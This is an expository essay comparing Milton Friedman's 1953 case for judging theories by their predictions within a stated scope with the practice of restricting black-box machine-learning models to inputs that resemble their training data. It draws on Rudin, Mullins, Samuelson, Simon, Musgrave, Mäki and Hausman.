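# Interpreting black-box predictive models by restricting them to domains resembling their training data

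## Black-box models, training distributions and two kinds of restriction

A predictive model is a rule that takes a description of a case and returns a guess about something unknown, such as whether a borrower will default, whether police will rearrest a released prisoner, or which particle left a trace in a detector. In machine learning, a computer works out the rule from past examples. Many such models predict well, but no one can usefully explain how. Someone who has to rely on one can ask for a simpler model or for a second tool that explains the complicated one. They can also keep the model and use it only on cases like those in its training data, where its accuracy has been measured.

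That last course resembles Milton Friedman's 1953 argument that economists should judge a theory by its predictions within a stated scope, whether or not its assumptions are true. Brett Mullins's series of blog posts, *Economic Methodology Meets Interpretable Machine Learning* (2020), compares Friedman's position with current arguments about black-box models. Judging the comparison requires distinguishing several terms that people often use interchangeably.

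### Error and the training distribution

*Machine Learning* (Duarte, Seljak and Terao, 2025), a review chapter for particle physicists, starts with a detector that has d sensors. Each particle produces a list x of d energy readings, and the physicist wants to infer its label y, say 0 for an electron and 1 for a proton. Nobody has a formula for the readings each particle produces, but a simulator can generate labelled examples. Training then adjusts the parameters of a flexible function f until f(x) is close to y on those examples.

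What counts as close depends on a loss function L. The simplest, the zero-one loss, is 0 when the prediction is right and 1 when it is wrong. The figure that matters is the risk, meaning the expected loss over all the cases that might turn up:

R(f) = E[L(y, f(x))], where the pair (x, y) follows the distribution p(x, y).

Under the zero-one loss, the risk is the probability of a wrong prediction. The p in the formula is the training distribution, from which the training examples are assumed to come. In realistic problems p is unknown, so the modeller can compute only the average loss over the n training examples, (1/n) Σ L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ)), which is called the empirical risk. To connect this average to the true risk, statisticians assume that the examples are independent and identically distributed, meaning that no example influences another and all come from the same p.

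The average loss on the training examples makes the model look better than it is, because the modeller chose f to fit those examples. A model that simply stored them all would score perfectly. Modellers therefore set some examples aside before training and measure the error on those. The textbook chapter *Generalization* explains that this works because f is fixed at the time of the test and does not depend on the test examples, so finding its error is the ordinary problem of estimating a mean. If a model makes 100 mistakes on 1,000 test cases, its estimated error rate is 10%, with a standard error of about one percentage point. This calculation does not depend on how f works internally. The estimate is no longer valid if the modeller uses the test set to make decisions about the model, so Duarte and colleagues prescribe a separate validation set for such decisions.

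Held-out testing thus gives a user a sound reason to rely on a model that nobody understands, but only for new cases that also come from p. Training has the same limit. *Supervising Feature Influence* (2018) notes that minimising risk constrains a predictor only on points from the distribution, so it does not distinguish between predictors that agree on those points. Suppose that the long-term employees in a lender's files are exactly the homeowners. A model that relies on employment and a model that relies on home ownership will then have the same error in training and in testing, but they will give different predictions for a long-term employee who rents.

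For language models, the training distribution p is hard even to specify. These models train on massive, barely curated crawls of the web, and *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* points out that evaluators neither know nor control what went into the training. Users who don't know what a model was trained on will find it difficult to restrict the model to inputs that resemble its training data.

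### Opaque models, black boxes and explanations

In Part I of the series, Mullins separates two ideas that are usually both called "black box". A model is opaque when it is too complex for a person to follow, like a neural network with millions of weights or a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, sometimes thousands. Mullins reserves "black box" for a model whose workings are unknown to the user. Someone who receives a model through a programming interface and sees only its inputs and outputs has a black box, however simple the model is.

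A model can be a black box because its formula is secret or because it is too complicated to understand. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, discusses COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate whether a person will be rearrested. Rudin cites evidence that COMPAS is not complicated, but its users cannot see how it works because a company keeps the formula secret. With a published neural network, anyone can list the input variables and read every parameter, and still be unable to say why it returned a given output. Rudin calls both kinds black boxes. For present purposes, the most useful definition of a black-box model is one whose user sees inputs and outputs but has no usable account of how one leads to the other. The cause may be secrecy, complexity or something else.

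Burrell (2016), in *How the machine thinks*, distinguishes three causes of opacity: corporate or state secrecy, technical illiteracy, and the characteristics and scale of machine-learning algorithms themselves. Disclosure would remove the first and teaching the second. On this view opacity depends partly on the person, and *Deep opacity and AI* (2025) accordingly treats it as a property of the relation between a person and a system. The third cause is harder to remove because it affects experts too. Doboszewski and Elder (2026), in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, trace it to the philosopher Paul Humphreys, who observed that in many computer simulations most steps cannot be inspected directly. They add a broader sense of opacity from Eric Winsberg's work on climate models, in which modellers may not fully understand why a simulation succeeds in some respects and fails in others. This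 second sense matters more for setting limits on a model's use, because someone who does not know why a model works has little basis for guessing where it will stop working.

An interpretable model is simple enough that a person can predict its behaviour with reasonable effort. A weighted sum of a few features and a short decision tree both qualify, but a tree with thousands of branches does not. Rudin's best-known example is a set of three if-then rules that uses only age and the number of past crimes. It predicts rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors.

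A post-hoc explanation, by contrast, leaves the black box in place. Rudin describes such an explanation as a second model, built afterwards to imitate the first. It describes how the black box works rather than how the world works. Rudin objects that the imitation must fail somewhere, since a perfect one would make the original unnecessary. Even an accurate imitation can mislead. ProPublica journalists fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that it depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin replies that age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so the imitation could use race even if COMPAS did not.

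Mullins thinks this argument defines explanations too narrowly, as approximations of the whole model. An explanation can be any reason for a model's behaviour, including one that applies only near one case. This disagreement matters for restricted domains. Rudin's objection is nearly unanswerable if faithfulness (the degree to which an explanation matches what the model does) must always be judged across all inputs. But if it can be judged on a set of inputs, an explanation can be exact on that set without covering the rest.

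### How data depart from the training distribution

Distribution shift is any difference between the distribution a model was trained on and the one it is used on. Since the joint distribution factors as p(x, y) = p(x) p(y | x), a shift can change how often each kind of input occurs, p(x), how outcomes depend on inputs, p(y | x), or both.

In covariate shift, the inputs change while the relation of input to outcome, p(y | x), stays the same. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) gives the example of a model that learns from posts on one social media platform and then has to classify posts from another. In concept shift, also called concept drift, the inputs stay the same but the relation changes. The same paper gives the example of a model that sorts news articles into local and world news. The same report on a city council is local news for a newspaper in that city but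 not for one abroad. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), on models that track what students have learned, calls concept drift perhaps the hardest shift to adapt to, because p(y | x) is what a supervised model estimates.

Another form is label shift, in which outcomes become more or less common but each still produces the same kinds of input. Physicists routinely encounter it because they often train models on equal numbers of signal and background events, although real signals are rare. A score of 0.9 from such a model, if well calibrated, means a 90% probability of signal in the training data, but only about 8% in real data where 1% of events are signals.

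The type of shift to expect depends on the data. According to *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024), covariate shift is prevalent in computer vision, where people label different images consistently. Tables of facts about people or firms are more prone to changes in the relation between x and the outcome, because they leave out variables that affect the outcome. A rule that confines a model to familiar inputs by checking only x can therefore detect a loan applicant who is unlike all earlier applicants, but not a rise in defaults among applicants who look just like the earlier ones.

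The division between covariate shift and concept shift also fails for inputs that could never have occurred in training. To say that the relation between inputs and outputs has changed, one compares p(y | x) before and after the shift at the same x, and for these inputs there is no earlier relation to compare with. *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2025) observes that the usual definitions are ill-defined when the sets of possible inputs before and after the shift do not match.

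### Restricting the use and restricting the explanation

Let D be a set of inputs, such as those that resemble the training data by some measure. One can use D in two quite different ways.

One kind of restriction limits the use of the model. The system returns f(x) when x lies in D and abstains otherwise, perhaps passing the case to a person. D is then the model's domain of applicability, where f is claimed to predict y accurately enough. The inner workings of f can remain as obscure as before. The other kind limits the explanation. The model still returns predictions for every input, but a simpler explanation g is claimed to match f only on D. Because this claim compares g with f rather than with y, an explanation can be perfectly faithful in a region where the model is wrong.

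Suppose a lender trained its model on salaried applicants. If the lender restricts the model's use to such applicants, a self-employed applicant gets no automated decision and goes to a loan officer. If it restricts only the explanation, the same applicant gets an automated decision that the lender has no explanation for. The second seems plainly worse for that applicant, although in both cases the lender could truthfully say that its explanation holds for salaried people.

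Doboszewski and Elder defend a version of restricted use. They argue that astronomers can establish that an opaque method is reliable under a specified range of conditions without knowing how it works inside, much as people learned to trust microscopes before they understood them. In their view, astronomers should trust such methods only where other methods provide independent checks on the results. Where such checks exist, Doboszewski and Elder see little need to push for interpretable methods.

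*The Shape of Explanations* (Mullins, 2023) analyses a family of restricted explanations. Algorithms such as Anchors take one case, query the black box on many nearby points, and return a rule, typically a few thresholds on individual features. All or most of the sampled points that satisfy the rule get the same label. The rule defines a box-shaped region around the case, and its coverage is the size of that region, ideally measured as the probability that an input falls inside it. When the input distribution is unknown, volume has to be used instead. Every rule that leaves an unbounded feature unrestricted then has infinite volume, so coverage cannot rank these rules. Measuring how much even a restricted explanation covers therefore requires the input distribution. Some functions have no such explanation anywhere. For example, a classifier that gives one label to rational numbers and another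 to irrational ones changes its answer within every interval, however small. Mullins conjectures that models in practical use do not behave like this.

A user can impose both restrictions with the same D. The explanation then has to be faithful only where the model is used, which is a much weaker requirement than Rudin's.

In Part II, Mullins describes a theory in Friedman's sense as a model together with a scope, the range of instances on which to evaluate its predictions. Mullins writes that machine-learning practitioners likewise restrict the use of their models to data whose distribution is "similar to the training data". The comparison is loose, because an economist can state a scope in words, while "similar" has no definite meaning until someone chooses a measure of similarity and a cut-off.

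In Part III, Mullins judges Friedman's position untenable in isolation, and does not offer the comparison as a defence of it. Mullins planned a Part V with one practical and one theoretical conclusion for interpretable machine learning, and a Part VI on where the analogy breaks down, but the series appears to have stopped with Part IV in September 2020. Dubovik and Dmitriev (2025), citing Mullins, discuss the comparison from the economists' side in *Artificial Intellect and Methodology of Economic Science*. They conclude that Friedman's approach still prevails in economics, at least in latent form, but reject relying on the black box alone in machine learning, where a wrong medical diagnosis could be catastrophic.

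Any such verdict based on the analogy depends on three questions. Must at least some of a model's assumptions be true for the model to be good? How should one judge a model domain by domain, when a test on one domain yields no error rate for another? Does confining a model to the region where its record is good remove the need to understand it, or turn that need into the problem of knowing where the region ends?

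## Friedman's case for judging a theory by its predictions within a stated scope

In the 1930s and 1940s, critics of the standard theory of the firm asked businessmen how they made decisions. Under the theory, each firm expands output until one more unit would cost as much as it brings in. The businessmen did not describe anything like that, and many said they priced at average cost. In *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, Milton Friedman (1953) replied that such answers do not test the theory. He thought the method was about as good as testing theories of longevity by asking eighty-year-olds why they had lived so long.

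### The argument

Friedman argues that a science aims to produce valid predictions about "phenomena not yet observed" that are not simply true by definition. These predictions can be about the past. If a hypothesis implies that something happened in 1906, and someone then finds records showing that it did, the prediction has succeeded. Predictions on a held-out test set in machine learning are similar, because the answers already exist but played no part in choosing the model.

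If prediction is the aim, economists should judge a theory by its predictions about the class of phenomena it is meant to explain. They should reject it if those predictions fail often, or more often than a rival's, and may tentatively accept it otherwise. A theory of market prices has to predict prices accurately, but it doesn't have to describe how managers think, which is a different class of phenomena.

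He then argues that every theory's assumptions are false as descriptions. A fully realistic theory of the wheat market would have to include the colour of the traders' eyes and the chemistry of the soil, and would be useless. Good theories explain a lot with a little, so they leave nearly everything out. This leads to the essay's most notorious claim, that "the more significant the theory, the more unrealistic the assumptions". A footnote adds that unrealistic assumptions don't guarantee a significant theory.

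Friedman argues that a critic who still wants more realistic assumptions can tell which departures from realism matter only by testing predictions. Leaving out a firm's costs is worse than leaving out the colour of its owner's eyes, because costs make more difference to what the firm does. But firms differ in both respects, so one can learn this only by adding each factor to the theory and seeing whether the predictions improve. For Friedman, an assumption is therefore close enough to the truth if the theory predicts well enough for the purpose. He concludes that the critics' two supposed tests, one of assumptions and one of predictions, "reduce to one test".

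The weakest step in Friedman's argument is his claim about false assumptions. Mäki points out in *Unrealistic assumptions and unnecessary confusions* that Friedman confuses leaving things out with getting things wrong. Every theory omits most of the facts, but that does not justify assuming that managers maximise profits if they do not. The objection seems right, but it does not refute the eye-colour argument, which is about how anyone finds out whether a departure from the truth matters. That problem is the same for a false statement as for an omission.

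### The falling ball

The essay's main example is the law of falling bodies, s = ½gt², where s is the distance fallen in feet, t is the time in seconds, and g is about 32 feet per second per second. The formula is exact in a vacuum. It gives a time of 2.5 seconds for a fall from a 100-foot roof, and a compact ball takes very nearly that long.

To test the formula by its assumption, one would measure the air pressure and decide whether it is close enough to zero. At sea level it is about 15 pounds per square inch, but whether that number looks large or small depends on the units, since the same pressure is 2,160 pounds per square foot or 0.0075 tons per square inch. The pressure is close enough to zero for the compact ball because the formula works, but not for a feather in the same air, because there the formula is wildly wrong.

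Friedman then imagines a ball falling from an aeroplane at 30,000 feet. By the formula, it covers the first 10,000 feet in 25 seconds (½ × 32 × 25² = 10,000) and is then moving at 800 feet per second, while the ball from the roof reaches only 80. Air resistance grows with speed, so the real ball falls noticeably more slowly than the formula predicts and stops accelerating well before it hits the ground. The prediction is worse than for the ball from the roof, even though the air at 30,000 feet is much thinner than at street level, which makes the assumption of a vacuum closer to the truth.

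Deciding whether a theory works requires a standard, because no measured time will match the computed one exactly. Friedman suggests two. If another theory is equally acceptable in other respects, their errors can be compared. If a more accurate theory exists but is harder to use, the purpose determines whether the added accuracy is worth the extra effort.

On this view, the formula means that in many circumstances bodies fall as if they were in a vacuum, and it is misleading to say that it assumes one. The essay's other "as if" claims are stranger. The leaves on a tree lie as if each wanted as much sunlight as possible, knew the relevant physics and could move wherever it liked. This hypothesis correctly predicts that leaves are generally denser on the south side of a tree, but less so where something shades that side. An expert billiard player makes shots as if solving the equations of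 motion. Firms behave as if they knew their cost and demand curves and maximised their expected returns.

Friedman gives a reason to trust the predictions about the billiard player and the firm without knowing the process behind them. A player who didn't usually find roughly the right shot would not be an expert, and a firm that strayed far from maximising its returns would tend to lose money and close. Similar reasoning applies to a trained model, since training keeps the parameters that give low error. But this kind of selection is evidence only about the conditions in which it took place, so it gives little idea of how the expert would play on a table with worn-out cushions.

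### Scope as part of the hypothesis

Friedman requires a theory to have a specified scope. Without one, economists could count every success for the theory and dismiss every failure as irrelevant, so prediction would not test it. For the falling-body formula, he says the important problem is to specify where it works or, more precisely, how large its errors are in various circumstances. He calls this specification "itself an essential part of the hypothesis" and expects people to revise and extend it as they gain experience.

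The full hypothesis is therefore the formula plus a statement such as "the error is negligible for compact objects falling from roofs, large for feathers and noticeable for very long drops". A compact ball that took four seconds to fall from the 100-foot roof would contradict that hypothesis, but a slowly falling feather would not.

Friedman accepts that assumptions can express a theory's scope. "The formula holds where air resistance is negligible" is a convenient summary of many observations. But he denies that anyone can use the assumptions to find the scope. In his words, "the assumptions are false for a feather because the theory does not work", and not the other way round. Similarly, he admits that he does not know where his leaf hypothesis holds, and guesses that it depends on things like the kind of tree and the soil. Its most obviously false assumption, that leaves can do mathematics,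 does not help him determine this.

A theory's scope includes the questions it is used to answer as well as the objects it is applied to. Someone drawing a demand curve on a blackboard can treat a chalk mark as a line with no width, but someone colouring in a map has to treat it as a surface, and a chalk manufacturer has to treat it as a solid. Friedman would likewise treat cigarette makers as perfect competitors, each taking the market price as given, to predict how a tax would affect retail prices. The same assumption would have failed to predict how they responded to price controls in the Second World War. Costs had presumably risen while the law capped prices, so perfect competitors would have produced less. The firms instead mostly kept to the legal prices and produced substantially more, apparently to protect their brands and market shares.

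He adds that economists would "doubtless" have recognised this before the event. If so, they would have relied on knowing something about why cigarette makers behave as they do, since they would have had no record of the model's errors under price control. Friedman allows for such knowledge and calls it judgement. No set of rules for applying a model can be complete, and only experience teaches a scientist which features of a new case to ignore. He thereby concedes that part of the model's scope depends on knowledge the economist has, which someone who knows only the model and its past errors lacks.

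### The domain of a black box

If we carried through Mullins's comparison in *Economic Methodology Meets Interpretable Machine Learning*, we would find a black box's domain by measuring its error in varied circumstances. A lender would record how often its model was wrong about salaried and self-employed applicants, in different regions, and in good years and bad. The model's domain of applicability would be the circumstances in which the error was low enough for the lender's purpose.

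In Friedman's terms, requiring an input to resemble the training data is like assuming a vacuum. It is a convenient way to state a domain, but only measured errors can show that the domain is the right one. Suppose an applicant is 0.3 units away from the nearest past applicant. That distance is not small or large in itself, just as an air pressure of 15 pounds per square inch is not. The model might predict well for some applicants who are unlike past ones and badly for some who resemble them.

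The user of a black box also has less theory to draw on than a physicist or an economist. Physicists have a more general theory of falling bodies that accounts for air resistance. They can use it to estimate where the simple formula will fail and to identify shape and speed as variables that matter. The lender has to guess which circumstances to vary. If it never thinks to compare applicants by type of contract, it may never find that the model fails for people on short contracts.

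A theory's assumptions can also provide indirect evidence for it. Friedman's example is the hypothesis that employers discriminate more by race or religion in industries with more monopoly. Economists are likely to find this plausible before anyone has tested it, because it assumes that employers in competitive industries pursue money single-mindedly, and other hypotheses with that assumption have succeeded. Sociologists, whose successful theories rarely assume this, will be more suspicious. A black box has no stated assumptions to share with other models. The success of other models of the same type is some evidence for the training method, but it does little to identify this model's domain, so the evidence for that domain comes almost entirely from the model's own record of errors.

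### "Any change in circumstances"

Early in the essay, Friedman gives economics a much more ambitious task: to make correct predictions about the consequences of "any change in circumstances". He has policy in mind. People who argue about a minimum wage, he says, mostly disagree about what the law would do, so they need predictions about a situation that does not exist yet, which a model confined to familiar circumstances does not provide. "Any change" could mean any change within the theory's scope, and in the conclusion he refers only to "changes in circumstances". But nobody has yet measured the theory's error under a new policy, so nobody knows whether the policy lies within that scope.

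Friedman ran into this problem in his later work. Picchio's *When the "Realism of Assumptions" Mattered* examines Friedman's 1968 presidential address to the American Economic Association, which criticised the Phillips curve. The curve describes a statistical relation in which inflation is higher when unemployment is lower. The relation held well enough in the 1950s and 1960s that, on the usual account, economists thought a government could lower unemployment by expanding the money supply and accepting more inflation. Historians dispute how many economists believed this.

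Friedman argued that the gain would be temporary. When spending rises, prices go up faster than wages. Workers judge their wages by the old prices, so they accept jobs that pay less than they think, and unemployment falls. Once they notice the higher prices, they demand higher wages, and unemployment returns to its earlier level, with more inflation than before. In the recession of 1973–1975, inflation and unemployment rose together, as his argument had implied they could.

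Picchio concludes that Friedman had to break his own rule to get this right. The curve had predicted well, but he attacked it by asking what workers believed. A defender of the 1953 essay could reply that the curve's good record did not cover a government trying to exploit it, so such a policy lay outside the scope. I accept that reply, but it only justifies saying that nobody knew what would happen. Friedman predicted that the policy would fail, and explained how, because he had an account of what produced the curve.

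A lender could make the same mistake. Suppose its model predicts defaults accurately under the current loan terms, and the lender uses it to choose customers for a new loan with much lower initial payments. The applicants may look just like earlier ones, but the new terms could change which of them default, and the lender can't tell from the model's past error rate whether this will happen.

### Reiss's defence of instrumentalism

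The best-known reading of Friedman's essay classes it as instrumentalism, the view that a theory or model should be judged by its predictions and not by whether its assumptions are true. Reiss (2012), in *Idealization and the Aims of Economics*, defends an instrumentalist position with an argument that Friedman did not give. Mullins sets out the argument's main steps in Part IV of *Economic Methodology Meets Interpretable Machine Learning*.

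Suppose a new model predicts exactly as well as the old one and is also true. If its truth brings some further benefit, such as accurate predictions about something else, one can ask for that benefit without mentioning truth. If it brings no further benefit, it is hard to see what the truth adds. Reiss says much the same about causes. People want to know them because this knowledge is supposed to help with other things, but it does not always help, and it is hard to get. According to one standard theory, inferring from statistics that C causes E requires holding fixed every other cause of E, so one must already know all of them.

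I find this convincing about what people should ultimately want from a model. It is less useful for choosing between models, because people must first be able to tell which model has the benefit they want. Friedman notes that the evidence never singles out one hypothesis. For example, a price that rises by exactly the amount of a tax fits both a competitive market with a horizontal supply curve and a monopoly with constant costs and a suitable demand curve. He would choose between such hypotheses by simplicity and fruitfulness, and he admits that the choice is partly arbitrary.

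The lender in the earlier example cannot tell from its files whether to prefer a model that relies on employment or one that relies on home ownership. If steady work is what enables people to repay, the employment model has the further benefit of being accurate on long-term employees who rent. The lender would like to test for that benefit directly, in line with the argument, but has no such renters in its files. It can still look for evidence about why people repay, and it has good reason to do so even if it doesn't care about truth for its own sake.

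Mullins reaches a similar compromise in *Economic Methodology Meets Interpretable Machine Learning*. Practitioners can agree that truth is not the ultimate aim and still use true or causal assumptions when these lead to good models. The effort needed to find such assumptions still counts against them. A lender could spend years learning why people repay, and its predictions about renters might not improve much.

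Friedman's argument works best when a model is used only in circumstances where its user has measured its error. The user can then require accuracy and check for it, so a true model that was no more accurate would be no more useful to them. People who restrict a black box to its training domain are trying to create that situation.

### Is the essay really instrumentalist?

Lawrence Boland defended the essay in 1979 as sound and coherent instrumentalism, while Paul Samuelson attacked its apparent indifference to true assumptions as the "F-twist". Mäki thinks the essay is too inconsistent for either verdict and calls it an "F-Mix". Friedman also writes that appearances are deceptive and that science looks for "a more fundamental and relatively simple structure" behind them, which suggests that he did care about truth.

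Mäki also separates two uses of "as if". When a ball falls as if in a vacuum, gravity is real, and the only fiction is that nothing else acts on the ball. When leaves grow as if they were seeking sunlight, the seeking is a fiction. He bases a realist reading of Friedman's essay on the first use, sets the second aside, and acknowledges that he is partly rewriting the essay.

Hoover (2004), in *Milton Friedman's Stance*, also arrives at a realist reading, but from Friedman's research on money with Anna Schwartz. In a 1963 paper, they imagine that the production of dressmakers' pins had followed a regular cycle for nine decades, turning before general business did and closely matching its ups and downs. They say that even this would not persuade them of a pin theory of the business cycle, because pins are a trifling part of the economy and no one can think of a way for them to move the rest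 of it. Hoover takes this as proof that Friedman cared whether assumptions were true. The example need not contradict the 1953 essay, which allows indirect evidence from other phenomena, but it shows that Friedman, in his own research, gave little weight to a close fit when nothing else supported the theory.

Hoyningen-Huene (2017), in *Revisiting Friedman's F53*, rejects both readings. He counts 173 uses of scare quotes in the essay's 41 pages, and they appear around the word "assumptions" about half the time it is used. He thinks Friedman meant ideal types, a term from the sociologist Max Weber that Friedman had met as a student of Frank Knight. On this interpretation, perfect competition is a deliberately simplified type that economists use to analyse markets, not a description of any actual market. Friedman, who had a policy of not replying to critics, did not settle the matter, although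 he reread the essay some fifty years later and found it basically right.

The comparison with machine learning relies on the instrumentalist reading. It fits the leaves example, where the hypothesis predicts a pattern without identifying what produces it. The falling-body formula is a poor match for a black box because it isolates a real force. A physicist who sees the formula fail for a feather can identify air resistance as the missing factor and correct for it. If a black box fails on a new group of applicants, the lender can mark that group as outside the domain, but the failure alone does not show which other groups to exclude.

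## Why the truth of assumptions may still matter

Friedman's critics mostly had in mind theories that economists apply far beyond the circumstances in which anyone has tested them. Someone who uses a black-box model only within its training domain claims much less for it, so only some of the critics' objections apply.

### How much a successful prediction supports

Paul Samuelson, a leading Keynesian economist, answered Friedman in a 1963 discussion paper. *Economic Methodology Meets Interpretable Machine Learning* presents his argument using three sets of statements. B is the theory, C is everything that follows from it, and A is a compact list of assumptions from which all of B follows. Each set implies the other two, so nobody can accept all of C and reject A.

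Friedman cares only about C⁻, the part of C that lies within the theory's scope. C⁻ is equivalent to a weaker theory, B⁻, with weaker assumptions, A⁻, and the success of C⁻ supports only B⁻ and A⁻. Suppose a theory assumes that managers know their marginal costs and maximise profits. It implies that a tax will raise the price of cigarettes, and also that managers will talk about marginal cost when they explain their decisions. If the price rises as predicted, the theory is right about prices. But it would be a fallacy to conclude that managers know their marginal costs, because many other theories imply the same rise.

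Mullins doubts that this deductive argument carries over to predictions that are only probable, but a version of it does. If two theories A₁ and A₂ both imply C⁻, then by Bayes' rule

P(A₁ | C⁻) / P(A₂ | C⁻) = P(A₁) / P(A₂).

Observing C⁻ can make both theories more probable, but it leaves the odds between them unchanged. The same holds for the lender's employment and home-ownership models, however many correct predictions they share.

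Friedman's best reply is to keep only A⁻ and give up the rest of A. A user who claims only that a model predicts well on a domain D needs only A⁻ to be true. This answers Samuelson, but the user can no longer cite the model's success on D as a reason to use it elsewhere.

The reply also assumes that someone has checked C⁻. Herbert Simon, who spoke in the same session, denied this for the theory of the firm. In *Testability and Approximation* (1963), he reduces the theory to three statements: businessmen want to maximise profits (X), they can and do calculate how (Y), and prices and quantities are at the levels that maximise profits (Z). Friedman would allow X and Y to be false as long as Z is true. But no one had observed Z. To check it, an economist would have to work out each firm's most profitable position, which is as hard for the economist as for the firm. So any support for Z would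 have to come from X and Y, and the evidence was heavily against Y.

A false assumption can do real damage when nobody can observe the quantity of interest. Hindriks (2005), in *Unobservability, tractability and the battle of assumptions*, discusses Robert Solow's 1957 method for measuring productivity growth, the part of output growth that more labour and capital do not account for. The calculation weights each input by its share of costs, which depends on marginal cost, and statistical agencies do not record marginal cost. Solow assumed perfect competition, in which price equals marginal cost, so that he could use shares of income instead. With constant returns to scale as well, the formula is

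productivity growth = Δq − Δk − α(Δn − Δk),

where Δq, Δk and Δn are the growth rates of output, capital and labour, and α is labour's share of income. If firms in fact charge μ times marginal cost, the correct weight is μα, and the formula overstates productivity growth by (μ − 1)α(Δn − Δk). Let μ be 1.2 and α be 0.7. In a boom in which labour grows four percentage points faster than capital, the formula overstates productivity growth by 0.56 points. In a recession in which labour grows four points more slowly than capital, it understates it by the same amount.

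Measured productivity would thus rise and fall with the business cycle even if true productivity grew steadily. Economists had found this pattern in American data, and in the 1980s Robert Hall traced at least part of it to the false assumption. They could not have found the error by comparing measured productivity with true productivity.

Black boxes can have the same problem when the outcome they are trained to predict is a proxy for the one of interest. A model that predicts rearrest accurately may still predict poorly who commits crimes, because police do not catch all offenders and may watch some groups more closely than others. Restricting the model to inputs that resemble its training data does not help, because the gap between rearrest and crime is present in both the training and test data.

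### Prediction without an answer to "why"

Stanley Wong's 1973 article *The "F-Twist" and the Methodology of Paul Samuelson* criticized both Samuelson and Friedman. Samuelson wanted a theory to be logically equivalent to the facts it describes, and Friedman wanted it to predict. Wong thought a theory should also give at least a tentative answer to the question "Why?", which neither aim requires.

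Picchio sees a possible reply in Friedman's point that evidence is never enough to single out one hypothesis. If so, scientists can never know that they have the true explanation, and may as well concentrate on prediction. But this argument goes too far, because hypotheses that fit the current evidence equally well can lead to different predictions about future evidence. Picchio thinks some basic testing would probably settle Friedman's own example, in which a price rises by the amount of a tax.

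Restricting a model's use does not affect Wong's objection. If a model cannot explain why people default, it cannot explain why salaried people default either. But not everyone needs an explanation. Picchio observes that a person can sensibly consult a barometer before going for a walk, relying only on the correlation between its readings and thunderstorms. A lender deciding how much money to set aside for bad loans can rely on correlations in much the same way, but a lender that has to give a rejected applicant a reason needs an explanation.

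### False assumptions as claims about scope

*‘Unreal Assumptions’ in Economic Theory* (Musgrave, 1981) argues that Friedman went wrong by treating all assumptions alike. The same sentence can express any of three kinds of assumption. A negligibility assumption is that some factor has too small an effect to matter, a domain assumption specifies where the theory applies, and a heuristic assumption is a temporary simplification that makes the theory easier to develop.

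Mäki, in *The truth of false idealizations in modeling*, discusses the sentence "The economy is closed", which many macroeconomic models include. Taken literally, it means that a country has no imports or exports, which is nearly always false. But an economist who writes it may be claiming that foreign trade has a negligible effect on the phenomenon under study. If the aim is to forecast inflation as accurately as central bankers expect, that claim is more likely to be true of the United States than of Finland, whose economy depends more on trade. It is also more likely to be true if the central bankers accept larger errors. So its truth depends partly on the economy and partly on what the forecast is for.

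If trade turns out to matter in Finland, the economist can instead claim that the model applies only to economies whose foreign trade is absent or negligible. This is a domain assumption (Mäki prefers "applicability assumption"), and it too is either true or false. The original sentence is false of Finland, but it may be true that the model doesn't apply there.

The economist might instead say that the closed economy is only a first step and that they will add trade later. That may also be true, but it describes the economist's plans and gives no reason to believe what the model implies about any actual economy. In *Kinds of Assumptions and Their Truth* (2000), Mäki therefore accepts Musgrave's case against Friedman except for assumptions of this kind.

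Musgrave conjectures that a negligibility assumption can turn into a domain assumption and then into a heuristic one under criticism, without anybody noticing. At the lender, for example, the modellers might begin by assuming that the type of employment makes no difference to the model's accuracy. When the model does badly on self-employed applicants, they say that it was only meant for salaried ones. When it does badly on some salaried applicants too, they call it a first version. By then they no longer claim that it is accurate for anyone, though the lender may still be using it.

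The instruction "Use this model only on data like its training data" is neither true nor false, but a lender who follows it relies on the assumption that the model is accurate enough for applicants who resemble past ones in the respects the lender measures. This domain assumption can be false. For example, applicants may match earlier ones in income, age and debts but work in an industry that has since begun to collapse.

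Friedman could accept nearly all of this, since he made the scope part of the hypothesis and required it to survive testing. He could add that we can learn whether a factor is negligible only by testing predictions. But he cannot keep the general claim that false assumptions do no harm, because a false claim about scope does harm. Mäki remarks that economists seldom state their applicability assumptions explicitly or test them systematically, and mostly rely on judgement.

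Simon proposed a "principle of continuity of approximation": if real conditions come close enough to a theory's assumptions, its conclusions will be approximately right. This holds exactly for a predictive model's error rate if closeness is measured by differences in probability. If no event differs in probability by more than 0.02 between the training distribution and the distribution the model now faces, its error rate can differ by at most two percentage points, because making an error is itself an event. However, the lender can't verify that condition in advance, since the events include defaults that have not happened yet. The principle also doesn't hold in general for single cases, since the model can be wrong about an applicant who is very similar to a past one it was right about.

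### Looking under the hood

Daniel Hausman thinks that economists have found Friedman persuasive because of an argument that the essay never quite states. Hausman (1992), in *Why Look Under the Hood?*, reconstructs it in roughly these steps:

1. A good hypothesis correctly predicts the phenomena it is meant to explain.
2. So the only test of a hypothesis is whether it correctly predicts those phenomena.
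3. So nothing else about it, including whether its assumptions are realistic, bears on its scientific assessment.

Hausman then applies the same argument to used cars. A good used car drives safely, economically and comfortably, so the only test of one is to drive it, and nothing a mechanic could find under the hood is relevant. No buyer believes this. The mistake is to move from a definition of a good car to a claim about how to recognise one. Driving the car would be a sufficient test if a buyer could observe its performance over its whole future, but a road test covers only a small sample of that. Economists likewise cannot check all of a theory's predictions, and they need the theory most where they don't already know the answer.

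Hausman grants Friedman, for the sake of argument, that only "narrow predictive success" matters, meaning success in predicting the phenomena the theory is meant for. Some false assumptions are then harmless, just as a broken air conditioner is harmless in Alaska. But to judge that an assumption is harmless, someone has to know both that it is false and where the theory will be used.

Inspection is most useful when the owner wants to use the car in a new way or when it breaks down. A new use has no performance record, so the condition of the parts is the main evidence. After a breakdown, the owner can tell from the record that something is wrong, but not which part to replace. Suppose the lender's model fails on people with short contracts. If the lender finds that the model treats this month's salary as if it would continue all year, the lender can predict trouble with seasonal workers too.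 Otherwise, the lender has to wait until people in each group start defaulting.

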